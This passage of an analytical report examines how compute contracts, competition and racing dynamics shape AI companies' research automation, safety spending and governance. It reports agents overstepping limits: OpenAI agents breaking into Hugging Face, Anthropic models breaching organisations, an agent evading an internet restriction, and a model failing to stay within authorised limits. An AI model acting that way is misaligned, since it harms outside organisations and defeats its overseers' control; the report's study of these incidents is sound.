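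Suppliers have more influence over which chips a developer uses. Amazon offers Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Google and AMD link part of their funding to leases or to the installation of their own equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Anthropic says that money from the share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment and lenders, which implies that these terms had constrained it. Researchers have to adapt their software to each chip design, so the choice of chip matters to them, but it is very different from choosing a research question.

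Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's biggest suppliers, also develop rival models. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they limited its compute or raised the price. Companies list such risks whether or not they have happened, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has done either. Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to spread its work over four kinds of chip. It has also begun leasing capacity under its own control, with partners providing the land, power and day-to-day operations.

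The clearest documented cases of owners limiting research come from companies that have their own AI developers. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as search and advertising. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and its recommendation systems in mid-2025, before Mark Zuckerberg promised his new AI division "industry-leading levels of compute". SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic while expanding a second site for its own models. In each case the owner decided how much compute its researchers would get. An owner that employs the researchers can also tell them what to study, whereas a company that only rents out compute, as Oracle does to OpenAI, cannot.

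### How purchase commitments bind later decisions

Anthropic's contracts also restrict its managers. Its filing of 10 November discloses $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs until 2045. An earlier total of $895.4 billion excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under deals with no fixed price, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

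Widely quoted figures of around $800 billion come from outsiders who added up the individual deals before the company disclosed its own total. These figures mix minimum payments with maximum ones.

Anthropic's revenue has to grow for it to afford its compute commitments. At its third-quarter pace, the company earns about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the coming year alone. Its cash could cover the gap for some time, but its bills rise as suppliers deliver more chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once they are fully in place. If compute continued to take up about half of revenue, Anthropic would need more than $210 billion a year, about three times what it earns now. It could reduce the average cost of the deals to about $66 billion a year by cancelling the SpaceX contract.

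In September, Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing capacity. It could not cancel about 80% of that spending or had to pay it whether or not it used the capacity. The company wrote of its deal with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A manager who halts a line of research saves very little money, because the chips cost almost the same when idle.

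But the manager could sell the capacity instead. As long as customers want more than Anthropic can supply, slowing research would free chips to earn money immediately. The commitments create a strong reason to keep the chips busy and a weaker one to use them for research. The reason to do research is that customers may otherwise leave for a better model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models. Mowshowitz goes further and reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan.

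If revenue falls short, lenders and suppliers share the loss. Under a $63 billion deal from October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

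Under another agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom could then convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. If Anthropic had issued all the notes, the higher rate would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. An executive choosing between a long safety study and a product that customers will pay for would have to take these terms into account.

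## Does competition push companies to automate research faster?

Handing research to AI agents speeds up a company's work whether or not it has rivals. Competition makes delays more harmful to the company, so managers are willing to keep slow human steps in the process for less time. This effect is plausible in theory and visible in some company decisions, but nobody has yet measured its size.

### What the last human steps cost

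In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a computer can finish a job when part of the job stays slow. Pistillo and colleagues apply his argument, now known as Amdahl's law, to AI R&D. Suppose agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *k* times as fast as people did. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, people still need 1 − *p* for their part and agents need *p*/*k* for theirs, so:

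speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Even if the agents' part took no time at all, the human part would remain, which puts a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*) on the speed-up. For a project that used to take 100 days, the formula gives these results:

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Ceiling with very fast agents | Days of human work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 20 |
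| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose a research project takes 100 days of human work without automation. Each percentage point of automation removes one of those days, but later points increase a company's output more. If the company runs one project after another with very fast agents, it could finish five projects in 100 days at 80% automation, ten at 90% and twenty at 95%. A five-day human review would add about a twentieth to the length of a project without automation, but would double its length at 95%.

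If agents are only ten times as fast as people, raising the automated share of research from 90% to 95% increases the pace by less than a third. The same change yields a larger gain when agents are faster, so companies will be more tempted to remove people as agents speed up, even if the people work just as they did before.

Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session could finish five times as fast. Research overall would speed up less, because one person can run several sessions at once and a waiting agent does not necessarily delay a project. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, but METR estimated that the company's pace of improvement had only about doubled. Amdahl's law helps explain the difference, since writing code is only one part of research.

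Both people and training runs limit how fast research can go. If the 100-day project includes ten days of human decisions and a ten-day training run, it takes at least 20 days, however fast AI does the rest. Removing the people cuts that minimum to ten days. To go faster, the company needs more chips or an experiment that uses less compute.

None of this requires a competitor, but Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition gives companies more to lose by waiting, especially if an early lead could become permanent. They cite an Anthropic paper from May 2026 on global AI leadership, which describes an early advantage compounding into a "durable lead" once models help to build their successors. If that is right, a company that delays by a few months could fall behind permanently, rather than losing only the few months of sales it would lose if followers can keep catching up.

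Trailing AI developers have so far kept catching up with the leaders. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind closed ones, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the market lead for long. But people still did much of the research during this period, so it is limited evidence about whether rivals would keep catching up after full automation.

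### How a close rival changes the choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious a leading team can be without losing its lead. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

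A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of building an AI that works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

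*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Had the leader chosen 0.4, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would prefer a nearly 10% chance of success to none. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

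Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for more teams and for teams that know less. The table uses these formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, so a difference in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
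| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three cases here. But when each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

More knowledge about capabilities is also dangerous. If a team knows no one's capability, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and makes its AI riskier even if it would have won anyway. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows that too much caution could lose it the race. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

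Frontier developers publish test scores for the models they release but keep their unreleased models largely secret.

The model does not include automation. Applying it to research means treating human review or approval as a precaution that slows research, which is reasonable for the five-day review but not for every task people still do. The model also has only one race, whereas a company that loses one product release can win the next. The stakes of each release are therefore lower than in the model, unless self-improvement makes a lead permanent.

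*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a continuing choice of pace instead of a single dash. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. If capability and safety start level, and the rate at which the firms discount the future meets a further condition, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain. But in one version of the model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the maximum pace of capability.

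Development costs nothing in that model. Real developers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for compute, which could discourage them from racing at full speed. However, much of Anthropic's bill is fixed in advance, so slowing down does not reduce that part.

### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds.

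Unsafe choices also added to a player's private risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have moved 12 steps instead of nine, with a 60% risk of a setback.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe noticeably less often than those facing 60%. A separate test of how much risk each person generally tolerates did not predict their choices.

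Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest versions of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often in later rounds.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant effect (*p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out the player's first move, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). The estimates imply that the effect disappears or slightly reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. These patterns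 came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

More importantly, everyone in the experiment had an opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gives the same game to language models, points out that choosing Unsafe earned more in each round whatever the opponent did. People might therefore have chosen it often even when playing alone. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would need a group with the same payoffs and risks but no opponent.

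The players also had no colleagues who could object and no public that would suffer from their mistakes. The finding about imitation still suggests that one company's shortcut could spread to companies that would not have been the first to take it.

### Safety teams without the power to stop a release

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports about disputes. The cases include the departure of prominent AI ethics researchers from Google, safety-related resignations at OpenAI, concerns about the controls on Meta's Llama models, and arguments over how quickly Microsoft released generative AI.

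Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its review process but the process loses its influence over decisions. For example, shorter development cycles leave reviewers less time, and a team that can only advise cannot stop a launch. Responsibility may also be so scattered among lawyers, engineers and product managers that nobody has to answer an objection. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, because a suppressed review team may be sincere and well qualified.

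Frimpong concludes that stronger competition can weaken oversight even at companies with established responsible-AI programmes. His evidence shows how this might happen, but not how often it does or how much competition contributes. He chose four companies, all competing hard, and did not compare them with a developer facing little competition. Public documents also rarely reveal what a reviewer said in a meeting or why a manager went ahead. He describes his method as a way to explore organisational processes, not to establish particular causes.

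The study is about ethical review in general, but shorter deadlines could also turn a manager's approval of an agent's proposal into the kind of formality that Aghion and Tirole model.

Many experts consider competition dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The specialists could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning races among developers or states that lead to unsafe releases, tied for the highest average severity at 3.49 out of 5.

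The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations took no further measures against AI risks. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or lower. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe is broad and includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

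### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is more direct evidence of one company's reasoning. Mowshowitz calls the plan for recursive self-improvement "closing the loop" and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it carries out the plan. On this reading, Anthropic considers automated research necessary to survive as a competitor, as well as a way to save time.

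According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warns investors that its precautions might hold back its progress against rivals that accept fewer limits. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports, citing a draft of the prospectus, that new models drive usage and revenue and that Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive.

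The sales figures make this believable. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month delay would presumably cost the company less than 80% of its sales, because some of those customers would have stayed with an older Claude model. But most of its revenue still comes from its newest products, which rivals can quickly replace.

Anthropic also warns that using AI to accelerate its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and test safeguards, as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

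A prospectus is imperfect evidence of a company's motives, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and, when selling shares, have reason to present their most ambitious project as essential. Still, Anthropic's policies on stopping have changed in the same direction as its statements to investors.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rulebook, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

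Anthropic made its willingness to stop depend on its position relative to rivals. This condition resembles the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. It is also stronger evidence than the experiment or the case study, because a company whose caution did not depend on competition would not need such a condition.

Anthropic repeated the condition in June, when it supported a pause on AI development only if several well-funded frontier developers in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the company then released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus,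 where Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators but treats a slower pace as something the whole industry would have to adopt.

A developer can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone. Each developer in a race may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all speed up, but still prefer speeding up to falling behind.

### When companies stopped anyway

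In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

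Another OpenAI incident in September led to a broader pause. An agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and reached an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, as given by Pistillo and colleagues, an automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

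Agents need tools to do research, so this pause directly slowed automated research at the company. Late in September, Reuters also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned product while Anthropic was releasing new models and preparing to sell shares.

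The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop before anything went wrong, because they followed incidents, some of which affected outside organisations. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. In November, its research staff were again using several workdays of agent effort for every human workday, so the pauses do not seem to have reduced its reliance on agents for long.

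Competition may have encouraged some of the caution. Business customers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent that exceeds its permissions, and a company known for such failures could lose them to a more careful rival. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition gives a company less reason to keep checking the agents that do its internal research, because outsiders may never see their mistakes.

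### Would a company without rivals automate as fast?

A company with no competitors would still want agents to do research. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, better models can open up new markets, and many people in the field would like to see what faster research could discover. A company could also automate research to improve safety, for instance by having agents check more of its models' behaviour than people could. It would also want to use the chips it had already agreed to pay for.

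Economic theory does not settle how much competition speeds up research. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise older models in which firms racing for a patent or a new market move earlier than they otherwise would. They also cite 2005 work by Aghion and others, which found that competition raises innovation up to a point and then reduces it, forming an inverted U. A firm with no rivals may have little reason to innovate because it can keep profiting from its existing product, while a firm whose rivals copy every improvement may earn too little from the next one to justify the expense.

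AI companies could in principle reach the far side of that curve. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April.

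So far, though, the best models earn a large premium. Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of customers' spending on the same platform. Companies can earn more by staying a few months ahead, which gives them a strong reason to speed up research.

The evidence that competition makes developers less cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them automate faster. Agents save any developer time and money, but only a developer with close rivals has to worry about losing customers during a five-day review. A monopolist would also lose money from the delay, because its next model would start earning later, but it could expect to keep its customers.

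## Does competition change what gets researched?

A company that hands research to AI agents still has to choose what they work on, and rivals may affect that choice even where they have little effect on the pace of research. Economists distinguish the rate of innovation (how much people invent) from its direction (which inventions they pursue). According to Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, economists have recognised since at least the 1930s that the direction responds to economic incentives. Those incentives can lead companies to crowd into the most lucrative problem, favour quick results over better ones, or neglect work that mostly benefits others.

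### Inventing for the biggest market

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models an economy with two inputs, such as skilled and unskilled labour, each of which uses its own technology. Inventors develop whichever technology earns them more. Technology for the scarce input can earn more because the goods that input produces are expensive (the price effect), while technology for the plentiful input can earn more because more people can use it (the market size effect).

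Under fairly broad conditions, when one input becomes relatively more plentiful, new technology shifts in its favour (Acemoglu 2016, *Directed Technological Change*, lecture slides). For example, if the number of skilled workers doubles, tools for them have twice as many potential users, but the goods they make become cheaper, so a better tool is worth less to each user. If buyers readily switch between the products of skilled and unskilled labour, prices fall only a little and inventors turn towards tools for skilled workers.

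The theory predicts which inventions will be profitable, but society may need others more. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) extends the theory to include costs and benefits to third parties and differences in profit margins. He finds suggestive evidence that markets substantially distort research in industrial automation, health care and energy, though his figures rest partly on rough estimates.

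### Two firms and two projects

A different problem arises when firms pursue the same discovery. Suppose two firms can each pursue project A, worth 100, or project B, worth 60, and each has an independent 50% chance of success on either project. If both pursue A, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so together they can expect 75, or 37.5 each, since they are equally likely to win.

| Choice | First firm expects | Second firm expects | Total |
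|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue A | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| First pursues A, second pursues B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Both pursue B | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

Neither firm will move from A to B, because its expected payoff would fall from 37.5 to 30. But the move would raise its rival's from 37.5 to 50, so their combined expected payoff is 5 lower when both stay with A than if one moved.

The waste occurs only when B is worth between 50 and 75. Below that range, two attempts at A are the best use of both firms, and above it, one firm switches to B on its own.

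A single owner of both firms would count the whole 80 and put one team on each project. But that owner might choose badly for other reasons. Suppose B would benefit society by 60 but would take customers from something the owner already sells, so the owner would gain only 30. Splitting the teams is then worth 50 + 15 = 65 to the owner, who instead puts both on A for 75. The owner also relies on one judgement of what each project is worth, whereas two independent firms might disagree and so try both projects.

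*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) describes a related result by Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, in which competing firms invested too much in the more profitable project and too little in the more socially desirable one. A merger eased the overinvestment but left the underinvestment in place.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's model extends the two-project example to many researchers and problems. They assume that the supply of researchers is fixed, that the value of each problem is known, and that whoever solves a problem first collects the solution's full social value. Each extra researcher raises the chance of solving a problem, but by less than the one before. Researchers go where the average payoff is highest, while a planner would put them where one more person adds the most. Under the standard assumptions about patent races, too many researchers work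 on high-return problems and too few on the rest. In an illustrative calculation, the best allocation was worth up to about 20% more than the market's.

The losses can be larger when researchers move on to new problems. A planner takes into account that a valuable problem left open today can still be solved next year, but a competing firm largely ignores this because most of the later benefit would go to others. Each discovery also forces the losing researchers to start again on another problem. In a version of the model where new problems keep arriving, competition wastes so much that all research together is worth only as much as if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. Patents do not help, because they reward whoever solves a problem but do not give anyone ownership of it beforehand.

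The fixed supply of researchers is a reasonable stand-in for compute, because AI developers cannot quickly get many more chips. The winner-takes-all assumption is less realistic. If OpenAI and Anthropic both build good coding agents, both can sell them, and customers benefit from more choice and lower prices.

### Why firms go for quick results

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two distortions in what firms research. Firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the social value. Research can therefore be too cautious or too ambitious, depending on which distortion is stronger.

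In their model, firms can switch projects for free and do not duplicate one another's efforts, as Hopenhayn and Squintani point out. Under those assumptions, the best plan is to put every firm on the best project, then move them all to the next. So whether it is wasteful for every AI developer to work on coding agents depends on how much they repeat one another's experiments. They probably repeat many, because they keep most of their unreleased work secret.

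Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes reward actual inventions, so they may produce the right amount of research on the wrong things. In a version of the abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warn that such policies may do worse than leaving the market alone.

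*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how the number of competitors affects what gets researched. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value because the first has already reduced the need for it. Developing the vaccine first gives a total of 13 (10 + 3), while developing the treatment first gives 11 (6 + 5).

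Firms may still start with the treatment if it is much quicker to develop. If a firm works on the vaccine instead, a rival may collect the quick reward, and the firm would then be one of many seeking what remains. The more rivals a firm has, the more it cares about being first. By attracting more firms, higher rewards can speed up research in a field while steering it towards less valuable projects.

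Bryan and colleagues fitted the model to data on the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. They estimate that a planner would have put 74% more firms to work on vaccines. Most of that gap disappears if firms earn the full social value of their inventions, and Bryan and colleagues attribute the remaining 10.2% to racing. So the larger problem in this case was that vaccine makers could not collect most of the benefit they created. The estimate comes from one industry in an emergency, but it is a reason not to blame every neglected line of AI research on racing.

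### What AI companies have reason to study

Businesses that use Claude to write software account for much of Anthropic's growth, so the market size effect favours research on coding. Coding ability also speeds up the developer's own research, so a developer would value it even without rivals. This makes it hard to tell how much of the emphasis on coding is due to competition.

Agents also make faster progress where a computer can score their work. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight and keep the best. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, argues that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

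Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. It is clear when a model fails a coding test, but a model that passes a safety test may have become safer or learned to hide its misbehaviour.

Automatic scoring would favour some research even at a company with no competitors, but racing can strengthen the effect. Suppose a safety method is worth 10 and a product improvement 6, a developer could keep the full value of either, and each takes an average of one month to find. The safety method then gives the better return per month. If agents make the product improvement three times as quick to find, its expected return rises to 18 per month, while the safety method's stays at 10. With enough rivals, developers will pursue the product improvement first, although its value has not changed.

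A developer keeps much less than the full value of most safety work. If it publishes a way to detect deceptive models, its rivals can use the method too, and the public benefits from every accident the method prevents. A developer with no rivals would keep more of that value, because all the models would be its own. It would still have too little reason to prevent harm to people who are neither its customers nor its owners.

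Research on public goods, such as better warning of epidemics or tools that help small organisations fix insecure software, has a similar problem because it may have many users who cannot pay for it. Even ordinary inventions benefit society about twice as much as they benefit the inventor, according to an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that Hopenhayn and Squintani cite.

### Why companies fund safety anyway

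Some safety research also makes products better. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. The method later became central to ChatGPT, because customers also want a model that does what they ask.

Developers also have to consider lawsuits, regulators and their reputations. A serious accident could drive away customers and make it harder to hire researchers, many of whom care about safety for its own sake.

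But customers can react only to faults they can see, and liability is limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $2 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage. Commercial reasons for safety research are therefore strongest for common, visible faults and weakest for rare disasters, which are the main concern of many people who study AI safety.

### How much safety research gets

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do research on making other AI systems follow human intentions.

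Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category, since a company can count routine tests of a new product as one.

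The promise would have mattered less over time even if OpenAI had fully kept it, because it covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute had tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 1% of the total three years later.

The episode is good evidence that safety research can lose out when chips are scarce, even after a public promise, but it is weaker evidence that competition was the cause. OpenAI was under pressure to serve customers and release new models, but it had also gone through a leadership crisis in which Sutskever sided against Altman, which may have weakened the team's position.

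Anthropic gave 6% of its AI R&D compute to safety work in a sample week of July 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of a fixed stock of compute. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $350 million on compute for safety work in those six months.

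Compute is an incomplete measure of effort. A team that reads transcripts or designs tests may need many skilled people but few chips, while one large training run can use as much compute as thousands of small studies. The result also depends on which work the company counts as safety. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track staff numbers as well as compute, and use tests and staff surveys to compare how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research. If agents made capabilities teams five times as productive and safety teams only twice as productive, safety work would fall behind even if its share of the budget stayed the same.

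Some safety research does suit agents. In the Anthropic project described earlier, agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a way to measure how well this works. The weaker model labels a set of examples, the stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers compare it with a copy of the stronger model that learned from correct labels. If the weaker model scores 60%, the copy scores 90%, and the stronger model scores 81%, the method has closed 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70%.

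Agents can try many ideas to improve a score like that without waiting for a person's opinion, but researchers can calculate it only because they already have the correct labels. When people need to supervise a system smarter than themselves, they may not know the right answers, so a method that scored well in the experiment could fail without anyone noticing. Success on such problems is encouraging for automated alignment research, but it is limited evidence about safety questions that have no score.

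### Putting protective technologies first

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and slowing dangerous ones. This strategy, usually called differential technology development, does not require less research overall. In the example by Bryan and colleagues, firms eventually invent both the vaccine and the treatment, but society gains 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if it comes second.

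Chan and colleagues give an example in which some AI systems become able to help people make biological or chemical weapons, and others become able to predict when and how attackers might use them. If the forecasting arrives first, society has better defences at every level of the threat. If forecasting is easier for agents to advance than weapons research, automation would bring about this safer order without anybody planning it. If safety research is harder to automate, as Chan and colleagues think it may be, automation would have the opposite effect.

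Many technologies can be used for both defense and attack. A system that finds faults in software helps a company repair them and an attacker exploit them. The outcome depends on who gets the system first and how long they have before others catch up, so a developer may do more good by giving defenders early access than by choosing a different research topic. Even then, defenders need time to install repairs, and faster research does not make hospitals or government offices update their computers sooner.

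People also disagree about how dangerous the wrong order would be. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace through deterrence, while others dispute this. Either way, deterrence would be less useful against an attacker nobody can identify.

Competition makes the strategy harder, because customers do not pay a developer extra for inventing things in a safer order. A developer that delays a dangerous capability also achieves little if a rival releases it a month later. Building protection against the capability sooner is more promising for a company acting alone, since the protection works whatever rivals do. Automated research could make this easier, because a company can move thousands of agents from product work to defensive work much faster than it could hire and train the same number of people. The company would have to give up the products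 those agents could have built, unless governments or other funders paid for the work.

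## Who has the final say inside a leading AI company?

Someone with enough authority would have to order thousands of agents to move from product work to defensive work. At most frontier developers that person is the chief executive, so much depends on who can overrule or replace them. Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement for this, and since its listing it has also been one of the best documented.

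### Two special shares at Anthropic

Members of the public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together, these shares carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, no matter how many exist. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It is held by Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

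Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four control it. The share carries no right to profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but they could sell or give away nearly all of that and keep their majority.

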